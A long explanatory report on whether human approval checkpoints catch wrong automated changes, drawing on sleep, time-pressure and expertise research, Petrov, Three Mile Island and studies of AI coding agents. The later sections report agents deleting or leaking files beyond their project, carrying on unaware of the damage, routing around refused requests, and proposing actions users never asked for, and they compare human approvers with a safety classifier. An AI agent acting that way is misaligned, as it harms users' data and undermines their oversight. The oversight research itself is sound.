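The fire game's scores allow a rough estimate of how much sleep inertia reduces the value of a review, if we assume that a score of 51% means the engineer gathers evidence at 51% of the usual speed. In the earlier worked example, when each minute of waiting counted as one minute of outage, a 16-minute review gained 22.5 minutes per proposal. A newly woken engineer would gain about 17.6. When each minute of waiting counted as three, the best review lasted about five minutes and gained 3.1. A newly woken engineer would lose about 3.6 in those five minutes, and no other length of review would produce a gain. Sleep inertia therefore does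 the most damage when the outage is most urgent, because the engineer can't wait for it to pass. An engineer who needs five minutes to find a laptop and log in will be past the worst of the grogginess before looking at anything, but those minutes count as waiting too.

Other experiments have also found that people perform worse just after waking. The University of Washington's *Sleep "Fog"* (2006) describes one in which nine people were worse at adding pairs of two-digit numbers just after waking than after 26 hours without sleep. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* mentions that junior military officers woken early in the morning by a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than others who faced it after waking normally. But in the paper's own experiment, night-time waking did not increase anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen.

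Stress on waking may make people react faster without restoring good judgement. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* discusses people who had to take control of an automated car after waking. They were especially slow to do so after the lightest sleep, but not after deeper sleep. The suggested explanation is that waking from deeper sleep was more stressful, which made people quicker and possibly more hurried. If that is right, a fast reply to a page is poor evidence that the engineer was fully awake.

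Exercise is a gentler remedy. Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, tested 42 volunteers after a full night in bed, and again after a three-hour night that followed a night without sleep. After the short night, people who had only tapped a key on waking reacted about 49 milliseconds more slowly at the second test, 15 to 20 minutes after waking, than at 55 minutes. Those who had spent five minutes on breathing exercises, stretches and squats were about 49 milliseconds faster than the key-tappers. After the full night, the key-tappers showed no clear slowing in the first 20 minutes. The study was not blinded, and a reaction test is very different from reviewing a failover. Still, five minutes of exercise adds little delay if done while the laptop is starting up.

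### How haste lowers the bar

Many psychologists model a quick choice as accumulating evidence. Each new piece moves the person towards one answer or the other, and they decide when the balance reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes decisions slower and more accurate. Under time pressure people lower it, so they decide sooner and make more mistakes.

Suppose the engineer makes one check after another, and each has a 70% chance of pointing to the right answer. The engineer decides when the checks on one side outnumber those on the other by a set lead:

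| Lead required | Average number of checks | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 70% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 93% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 97% |

Reducing the lead from three to two saves three checks but lowers accuracy by nine percentage points. That can be sensible if each check takes a minute and the outage is expensive. The best wait in the earlier formula got shorter for the same reason.

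The table assumes that the engineer starts with an open mind, but someone who has approved harmless failovers for a year will lean towards yes. Suppose that expectation counts for as much as two favourable checks. With a required lead of three, the engineer approves after one more favourable check, but refuses only after unfavourable checks outnumber favourable ones by five. This engineer catches about 57% of wrong failovers. If haste then lowers the required lead to two, the head start alone is enough for approval, so the engineer makes no checks and catches no wrong failovers.

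The same small amount of haste lowered the open-minded engineer's catch rate by nine points and the other engineer's by 57 points, to zero. The numbers are invented, but they show how time pressure and long experience of harmless requests could do much more damage together than either does alone.

### What people look at when they hurry

Time pressure can also change which evidence people collect. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, tracked the eyes of 26 students as they chose between a sure amount of money and a gamble with the same expected value. For example, a student starting with 60 yuan could gamble for a 25% chance of keeping it all, or take a sure option worded as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan". A *framing effect* is a change in people's choices when only the wording changes. Each student made 144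 choices with no time limit and 144 with a one-second limit.

Without a time limit, students gambled 36% of the time when the sure option was a gain and 49% when it was a loss, a gap of 13 percentage points. With one second to decide, they gambled 11% of the time for a gain and 85% for a loss, a gap of 74 points. Their eyes also settled on the options about half as often, 5.0 times per choice instead of 9.8. Students with plenty of time looked more at the gamble, while hurried students looked more at the sure option, which was the only part whose wording changed.

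The true increase may be smaller. Another analysis of the same experiment implies that students without a limit gambled about 63% of the time in the loss version, instead of 49%, which would roughly double the original gap. Unlike the hurried students, the unhurried ones also had instructions to consider carefully and saw their points after every choice. In a second experiment with 24 students, the two options appeared half a second apart, and time pressure alone no longer reliably changed the framing effect. When hurried students faced a sure loss, however, they gambled 71% of the time if the gamble appeared first and 53% if it appeared second.

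"Failover will reopen the shop" and "Failover may lose the last 40 seconds of orders" can both be true of the same proposal, and a hurried engineer may give too much weight to whichever comes first in the approval request. The engineer may also rely more on the software's recommendation.

Time pressure has made people take more risks in some experiments and fewer in others. Lin and Jia (2023), in *Time Pressure Affects the Risk Preference and Outcome Evaluation*, had 38 students bet either 10 or 50 jiao, with an even chance of winning or losing. The students chose the larger bet most often when they had only one second. However, the larger bet was always on the right and all the students were right-handed, so some may have just pressed the easier key. Lin and Jia also describe earlier experiments in which time pressure made people more cautious. All this work uses deadlines of a few seconds,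 while an approver usually has minutes. The evidence that hurried people look at less information is stronger than the evidence that they will approve more changes.

### Experts who decide quickly

Some people spend years making good decisions under time pressure. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire. They had an average of 23 years' experience. The commanders said they hardly ever compared options, though Klein had expected them to compare a few. Across more than 150 decisions, they compared options side by side in fewer than one in eight. In about four out of five, they recognised the kind of fire and knew from that what to do.

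Klein called this *recognition-primed decision making*. A familiar situation brings to mind, all at once, what should happen next, which signs matter, what the crew can hope to achieve, and the usual action. The commander then imagines carrying out that action in this building. If the imagined action works, the commander gives the order. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the plan, and move to the next most obvious one only if the first can't be fixed.

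In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to fight what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire that size. The lieutenant couldn't say what was wrong but ordered everyone out. The fire was in the basement beneath them, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards.

This is a serious objection to the more pessimistic reading of the evidence on haste. An expert may decide quickly because each clue gives them more information, without lowering their threshold. If each check in the earlier example pointed the right way 90% of the time instead of 70%, an engineer who required a lead of two would be right 99% of the time after about 2.4 checks. The less experienced engineer needed 6.4 checks to reach 93%. Recognition also uses little working memory, the ability that stress most clearly impairs.

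Klein's evidence is limited because the commanders described their decisions from memory, and people may forget options they considered briefly. Nobody compared the results of those decisions with what another action would have achieved. Also, unlike a commander, who thinks of the action, an approver receives one that software has chosen, along with a diagnosis that may suggest the wrong pattern. The approver can still do the last step by imagining the failover running and asking where it would go wrong.

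Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, worked with Klein to establish when each of them was right. Their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* sets two conditions for trusting an expert's quick judgement. The environment must be regular enough that the signs a person can see reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events generally don't, however experienced they are.

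Some incidents pass this test easily. A service that slowly runs out of memory produces the same graph every time, and it is clear within minutes whether a restart has fixed it. An engineer who sees this twice a month will soon judge it well and notice when the graph has the wrong shape.

Database failover is much less regular. A dead database and one that has lost its network connection can look the same from outside. Feedback is also poor, because a company may discover missing orders only days later, when somebody reconciles the accounts, and if the engineer refuses a failover, nobody finds out what it would have done. Engineers get even less practice. If the automation proposes one failover a month, six engineers share the rota, and 5% of proposals are wrong, each engineer decides on two a year and meets a wrong one about once every ten years. After five years on the rota, most of them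 would never have seen one of the wrong proposals that the checkpoint is there to catch.

Kahneman and Klein point out that a person can be an expert in some parts of a job and not in others. An engineer may be excellent at recognising network faults but have no basis for judging how much data a failover will lose. The engineer may not notice the difference, because people can be as confident in a lucky guess as in a skilled judgement. Stress may make this worse, since Smith, Bisby and colleagues (2024) found in *Hot metacognition* that people were worse at judging their own accuracy after acute stress.

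So the approver's intuition is most reliable on faults that recur, which are also the easiest to hand over to software. Microsoft advises automating whatever approvers consistently approve. That would leave engineers with the unfamiliar faults, much as Bainbridge described.

The hardest of these are the ones that look familiar. An engineer who gets the recurring alert in Google's example will probably suspect the same cause as before, and will usually be right. An expert's best protection against a mistake is to notice that an expected sign is missing, as the lieutenant did. But the lieutenant was awake and in the room, and could feel the heat. The engineer has a few lines of text on a phone. Even after noticing that something is wrong, the engineer must still work out an unfamiliar fault step by step. That takes the working memory and flexibility that stress tends to reduce, and more time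 than a hurried engineer is likely to allow.

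## What the approver can know when the request arrives

An approver often has to decide before learning much about the state of the system. Even a calm, fully awake engineer can't tell from a few lines on a phone whether the standby has the orders from the last minute.

Researchers call this kind of knowledge *situation awareness*, which means knowing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels. At the first, a person notices the relevant facts, such as that orders are failing, the main database has stopped responding, and the standby is 40 seconds behind. At the second, the person understands what those facts mean together, perhaps that the main database is still running behind a broken network link. At the third, the person predicts what will happen, for example that if the failover goes ahead, both databases may accept orders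 for a while and somebody will have to reconcile them by hand.

The decision to approve depends on the prediction, which is only as good as the approver's understanding of the situation. Endsley, in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on how well people take in and interpret this kind of information, and stress tends to impair both.

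### Starting from outside the loop

People who control a system by hand build up situation awareness by seeing how it responds to each action. When they only monitor automation, they have fewer chances to learn. If the automation then fails, they tend to cope worse than someone who was in control all along. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop problem*. An engineer woken at home by an approval request is even further out of the loop, because they haven't been monitoring the system.

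An approval request can quickly give the engineer a picture of the situation. For example, "Main database down, failover recommended, expected data loss under one minute" contains a fact, an interpretation and a prediction, one for each of Endsley's levels. But all three come from the software, so an engineer who simply accepts them also accepts any mistakes in them. To find those mistakes, the engineer has to assess the situation independently, using other evidence, which takes time.

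The plant operators Bainbridge described allowed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. Even 15 minutes would use up two-thirds of what the best review gained in the earlier worked example. A single online service is probably quicker to grasp than a whole plant, and an engineer who has already been working on the outage for an hour may need no extra time. Whether a request is worth sending can therefore depend on who receives it.

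### What is usually missing

An engineer who has just opened the laptop usually lacks four kinds of information:

- what caused the fault
- how far the proposed change will reach
- what other people have recently done to the system
- whether the instruments are right

The cause matters because different faults can look the same and need different repairs. If the main database has a broken disk, moving to the standby will help. If a faulty software release is flooding the database with queries, the standby will receive the same queries and probably fail too. The engineer needs to know only enough about the cause to tell these cases apart.

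A failover may affect systems well beyond the database. For example, a payment service might still be sending records to the old machine, or a nightly report might be halfway through reading from it. The team that wrote the failover tool may not know that either exists.

Incidents involve several people at once, which makes it hard to see what others have done. If a colleague replaced a network device three minutes ago, the main database may be about to come back without a failover. The software cannot detect the replacement unless the colleague recorded it somewhere the software can read, but the engineer may be able to find out by asking on the call.

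The most awkward gap is not knowing whether the instruments are right, because the engineer needs them to fill the other three gaps. For instance, a broken network link can make a healthy database look as if it has failed. Two famous incidents show how much can depend on whether a person believes a reading.

### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Satellites watched the American missile fields, a computer decided whether their signals meant a launch, and Petrov's centre had to validate any warning before passing it on, so his role was close to an approver's. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), ground radar could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack. The satellites, which had joined the system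 only that year, were supposed to extend this to about 30 minutes.

A siren sounded and the word "LAUNCH" lit up. Within minutes it sounded again, and the system eventually reported five missiles. In a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, Petrov said 120 technicians and officers jumped up and looked towards him. The emergency protocol, which he had written himself, required him to tell his superiors that the country was under attack. They would have had about 12 minutes to decide how to respond.

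Petrov doubted the warning because it showed only five missiles, and he had learned to expect hundreds in an American first strike. He also knew that ground radar, which he considered more reliable than the satellites, had not confirmed a launch. This was weak evidence so early on, because radar could detect missiles only well after takeoff. He reported a false alarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview, quotes him as saying he was "only 50/50".

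Forden and colleagues think the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds over Montana. Its designers had chosen a very shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. As more clouds caught the sun, the computer counted more launches. The five warnings therefore had a single cause, and each new one added much less evidence than it seemed to, but the growing count could easily have convinced a frightened officer that the attack was real.

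Petrov doubted the warning because of what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably begin and how far to trust a new set of satellites. The computer did not use this knowledge, so his case fits the context argument for a checkpoint. His decision was also reasonable at 50/50 odds of a real attack, because the two possible mistakes had such different consequences. Confirming a false attack might have contributed to a nuclear war. If he had dismissed a real one, the radar should have revealed it later, and his superiors would have lost about 15 minutes of warning. Petrov may not have reasoned this way at the time, though. He told the Associated Press that he had no time to think about starting a world war and was only judging how reliable the computer's information was.

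Petrov probably didn't save the world single-handedly, because several levels of command stood between him and any decision to launch. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's nuclear forces, told the Los Angeles Times that the leadership would have waited for the radars anyway. Petrov's rule of thumb would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a handful of missiles. Still, within a few minutes he correctly judged that the computer's warning was false.

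### Three Mile Island and the rising water

Four years earlier, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had also trusted their training over an automatic system, but they were wrong and the reactor was ruined.

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The water cooling the reactor heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off the pressure. Within eight seconds the reactor had shut itself down. Its fuel still gave off heat, as fuel does after any shutdown, and needed cooling.

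The relief valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open. Steam and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room gave the operators the impression that the valve had shut, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

After two minutes the pressure dropped sharply, and two emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were more worried about the rising water level in the pressuriser, a tank that helps control the pressure in the cooling system. They had learned in training never to let the system fill completely, because they might then lose control of the pressure and damage the equipment. About two and a half minutes after the emergency pumps started, the operator Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the flow from the other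 to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising level had led him to believe the injection was "excessive".

The gauge correctly measured the level in the tank, but the operators took it as a measure of how much water the whole system held. At first the level rose partly because the remaining water was heating up and expanding. Then, about five and a half minutes into the accident, water in the reactor began to boil and the steam pushed more water up into the tank, so the shortage of water in the reactor was now raising the level on the gauge.

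Other readings indicated a leak. The pressure was falling while the temperature stayed constant, which should have alerted the operators. The drainpipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a slight leak had kept that pipe close to 200°F for some time before the accident, so the supervisor, William Zewe, attributed the high reading to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, the operators could not silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that recorded the alarms fell more than two hours behind.

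The operators also lacked information about other workers' recent actions. Eight minutes into the accident, they found that two closed valves were keeping emergency water out of the steam generators. Workers had closed those valves for a routine test two days before and may never have reopened them. The closed valves made no significant difference to the outcome, but they gave the operators another problem to solve while they were working on the main one.

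At 6:22 a.m. somebody closed a backup valve and stopped the leak. Frederick credited a supervisor who was arriving for the next shift, but he also said that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. By then much of the damage was under way, and the metal casing around about 90% of the fuel rods failed. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

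The pumps started automatically, without an approval checkpoint, and the operators reversed the change after it had taken effect. But the result was the same as if they had wrongly refused to approve it, and a checkpoint would have let them make that mistake two and a half minutes sooner.

The operators at Three Mile Island were not unusually careless. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced a stuck relief valve and a rising pressuriser level, and had also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at only 9% power, and the incident had no serious consequences. An engineer at the company that built both reactors warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core. Nobody passed the lesson on to the Three Mile Island operators.

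### When a person's information helps

Petrov and the Three Mile Island operators both compared what the machine was doing with what their training had taught them to expect, and both trusted the training. So advice such as "trust your experience" would have been right for Petrov and disastrous at Three Mile Island.

Petrov and the operators differed in the quality of their information. Petrov knew relevant things that the computer didn't take into account. The operators trusted a level reading and overruled pumps that had responded correctly to falling pressure, but the level was a worse guide than the pressure to how much water covered the fuel. A person adds protection when they have information that the automation lacks, but removes it when they trust a worse signal than the one the automation used.

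Suppose the failover software is right about 95% of its proposals, and an approver with separate evidence is right 80% of the time, whether or not the software is right. The two will disagree on 23 proposals in 100, and the software will be right in 19 of them. The approver can still be useful, because in the earlier example a wrong failover caused 1,440 minutes of outage and a wrong refusal only 60. Averaged over all proposals, the approver's refusals would prevent 57.6 minutes of outage per proposal and add 11.4, not counting the time spent waiting for approval.

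Suppose the approver relies on the same misleading readings as the software, and so catches only 20% of its mistakes. The time approval saves drops to 14.4 minutes per proposal, while the time lost to it stays at 11.4 minutes. With a ten-minute wait, approval would lose more time than it saves.

At Three Mile Island, by contrast, a wrong refusal was the greater danger, because too much water could have caused trouble but too little destroyed the reactor. If a wrong refusal loses 1,440 minutes and a wrong approval loses 60, even the approver with separate evidence saves only 2.4 minutes per proposal by blocking bad changes and loses about 274 by blocking good ones. An approver good enough for database failovers could therefore do great harm if asked to approve emergency cooling.

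An approver can't calculate any of this during an incident, but they can ask what a reading measures. The relief valve's light showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's position. A green "replication healthy" label might mean only that two databases are connected, while the last minute's orders are still waiting to be copied. An engineer who knows this has good reason to check further before approving.

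### Amazon and the outdated wiki

Documentation that no longer matches the system can also mislead people. In March 2026, after a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools. In that incident, according to the company, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to a user error that its systems had allowed to spread further than it should have, and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

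Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, quotes Amazon as calling the tool "an agent". Citing the Financial Times, Roytburg reports four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. Amazon did not say which incident involved the bad advice, so it may not have been the six-hour outage.

The AI's advice could affect the live system only if a person acted on it, but that safeguard failed. The engineer apparently had no better information than the agent, or didn't use it. Someone who had worked on that system the week before might have spotted the mistake at once, while an equally careful colleague from another team might have followed the same advice. Amazon gave too little detail to show whether the engineer could have checked the advice or how long that would have taken.

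Accounts of the company's response conflict. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's retail technology. The email reportedly described plans for more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon told Rogelberg that it has no such requirement. Amazon also denied in its own statement that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

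Other outlets reported broader measures. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider story based on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, which required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. A rule for every change to a critical system isn't specifically about AI tools, so these reports could be accurate without contradicting Amazon's denial. The Financial Times account is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless Amazon considered the sign-offs and then dropped them.

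Whatever Amazon decided, a senior sign-off would have prevented this kind of mistake only if the senior engineer knew that the wiki was out of date. Senior engineers may be more likely to know, since they have often seen a system change over several years. But one who checks the advice against the same wiki page will find the same outdated information.

### Requests that show the command but not its effect

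A much larger collection of cases comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software on a person's computer. Many of them ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of such agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or having flaws that could let them do so. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. In 158 of the reports, somebody had suffered confirmed harm.

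Failures in human review were a contributing factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to make a sound decision. Some reports belong to both groups.

The uninformative requests showed the command the agent wanted to run, but not what it would do to the user's files. In one example, a user asked an agent to replace a single word in a file, and the agent requested approval for a dense script with several steps. Short commands can be just as obscure. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Zhong and colleagues also describe an ordinary-looking build command that could run malicious code from an outside software package and read the user's private login key. Reading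 the request more carefully would not reveal this, because the malicious code is in the package and not in the command.

The agent often missed the damage too. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The damage also reached further than users might expect, as 42% of the reports of harm or demonstrated attacks involved files outside the agent's project. An approver who asks such an agent what a command will affect may get a confident but wrong answer. Zhong and colleagues therefore want the computer's file system to record what each command actually does.

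These figures can't measure how often approval requests are uninformative, because people post about disasters rather than the thousands of requests that went well. It is also easier to blame a confusing request after losing a folder. A database failover is a more standard action than an arbitrary script, so its designers can describe its effects in advance. But they can describe only the effects they know about, and they may not know that the payment service is still sending records to the old machine.

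*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and a subsequent survey of 115 others. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. When another question asked about attention in general, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, so some people evidently think they are paying close attention without reading each request carefully.

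While 73.0% of the 115 believed that they fully understood what their agents did, 62.6% sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed. The interviews may explain both figures, because people felt they understood the results they could see, such as changed files, but were much less sure what the agents did out of view. One interviewee said that an agent had done something other than what they expected when they approved the action.

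Practitioners can't examine everything, so they use rough signs of danger. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so for unexpected requests. When a request doesn't fit the task, 67.3% are less likely to grant it. Practitioners also consider whether they could undo the damage. One interviewee, wary of deletions, keeps backups to recover from mistakes.

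Petrov used a similar test when he noticed that five missiles didn't fit a first strike. The test catches a wrong change only if it looks odd, and a harmful "setup.py" looks normal. The test is harder to use during an incident because nobody yet knows what is wrong, so almost any repair can seem to fit. Urgency also makes people less likely to check. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some work told Salerno and colleagues "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the result afterwards. Testing afterwards is reasonable for code on a laptop, but an engineer who tests a forced failover on the live database can't recover the orders it loses.

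The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits during everyday programming, and Salerno and colleagues did not observe their decisions. People may remember their careful moments better than their careless ones, so the true share who read requests carefully could well be lower than 47.7%.

Refusing a request can leave the approver uncertain too. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had tried to set. An engineer who refuses a failover has the same problem if the software can then try something else, such as restarting the main database. The engineer needs to know what the software will do next before refusing.

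## How often approvers catch a wrong change

Poor information, haste and broken sleep should all lower the catch rate, but it is hard to know by how much. Approval records rarely show which changes were wrong, so researchers usually plant errors themselves to measure how often approvers catch them.

### One dangerous command per session

The catch rate of 13.6% in the earlier worked example comes from a test Anthropic ran on Claude Code, its AI agent for writing software. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers approved or refused the agent's requests to run commands. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful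 could run.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command. The company's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

With this many testers, the sampling error in the 13.6% is probably no more than about two points either way. Repetition had a much larger effect, lowering the share of dangerous commands that testers refused from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval in the worked example needed a refusal rate of about 16% to break even, so these testers would barely have justified the wait at the start and would have fallen far short later.

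The decline fits *habitual approval*, also called approval fatigue, in which people approve by reflex after many harmless requests. Habit may not explain all of it, because testers who click quickly get through more requests, so those who reached their fiftieth may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, which makes the catch rate harder to interpret. Claude Code's real users refuse about 3% of command requests. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, they were nearly six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one early in a session, but less than twice as likely after 50 requests. By then, their refusals would have been only a little better than random.

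An AI agent investigating an outage may ask the on-call engineer to approve every query it runs. A failover proposal could then come after 50 query requests, even though no engineer will see 50 failover proposals in one night.

### What a high approval rate can hide

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests that many people are approving by reflex, though it accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. If one request in 200 is harmful, even a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of all requests.

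The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. They probably reject many of these because they want something done differently, not because the plan is dangerous, so 39% isn't a catch rate either. It does suggest that people who approve single commands with little scrutiny will challenge a plan they understand, which is a reason to consider asking for approval at the plan stage.

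According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that skips permission requests or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests. Catch rates measured among people who answer requests therefore exclude users who have stopped receiving them.

Some of these people still pay attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another study by the company, based on millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced step-by-step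 approval with watching the agent and intervening.

Some of those interruptions had little to do with mistakes, since people also stopped the agent because it was slow or to do the next step themselves. Watching is also safer with code than with a forced failover, which may lose the orders before anyone can interrupt it.

### From paid testers to on-call engineers

An engineer responsible for the shop has advantages that the testers lacked. The testers didn't own the system and lost nothing if it broke, while the engineer may have to spend the next day repairing orders. The testers also had little of the knowledge that the context argument depends on, such as which other services use the database. They answered requests during other work, whereas a failover proposal would probably get the engineer's full attention.

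Other differences favour the testers. Their planted command was clearly dangerous, but a wrong failover can look exactly like a right one. They weren't handling an incident, so they hadn't just been woken and no customers were waiting. They also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. It is hard to say whether an engineer would do better or worse overall.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result also doesn't show whether every tester would catch about one dangerous command in seven or one tester in seven would catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could catch most dangerous commands by choosing its approvers carefully. The experimenters would have had to test the same people repeatedly to find out which is true.

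Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making the classifier the default, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The research vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled those it designed the classifier to block, the 89% overstates how well the classifier works.

The company also studied real work, where users' own systems were at risk. A model graded the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety monitoring had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This partly addresses the objection that the testers had nothing at stake. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may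 have preferred to approve commands by hand. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they aren't rates of harm in ordinary use.

A smaller test in the earlier post is more favourable to human approvers. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the changes' history. Users have information the software lacks, because they know what they meant. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards, so people had evidently caught some of them.

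The classifier's 89% wouldn't carry over to failovers either. In the design the post describes, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. If the agent's query showed that the standby was twenty minutes behind, the classifier wouldn't see that result.

Despite the results of its experiment, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The advice makes sense if people read one drastic proposal more carefully than the fiftieth routine command, which is plausible but which the experiment didn't test.

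### Approvers with nothing else to do

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found a much higher catch rate among people with no professional software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated AI assistant through a scripted day of emails, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the user's requests, such as reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

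One group of 34 people decided on each action separately. They approved 40.3% of the excessive actions, so they caught about 60%. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing indiscriminately. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers for several reasons. Supervising the assistant was their whole task. They read descriptions in ordinary language, such as "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", instead of computer commands. And more than a third of the proposals were excessive, which helped because people tend to miss rare targets. An on-call engineer also has one decision to concentrate on but, like Anthropic's testers, hardly ever sees a wrong proposal.

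The 60% catch rate also depends on what counts as wrong. Thirty of the 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which the user hadn't requested but might not mind. Leaving that action out raises the catch rate to about 68%. Other approvals are harder to excuse, since about a third of the group let the assistant read private messages and about a third let it permanently delete the timesheet. However, no one's real messages or money were involved, and people may guard their own more closely.

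### Why rules made in advance did worse

If people judge badly in the moment, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan had another 35 participants set a rule for whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never act in each of four cases: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For the remaining 44 participants, software allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven excessive ones.

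| Arrangement | Requests per person | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Software asks about doubtful actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of the 140 rules they set in advance, which left those decisions until an action came up. These included most of the rules about private information, where "never" would have blocked only excessive actions. Of the 245 excessive actions across the group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "go ahead" rules allowed 15. Participants were asked to approve the other 199, and they approved 133.

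If they had approved those 199 at the same rate as the first group, who decided on every action, about 95 of the 245 excessive actions (39%) would have gone ahead, close to the first group's 40%. Instead, 148 (60%) went ahead. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from what people decided when the assistant asked for approval, rather than from the rules themselves.

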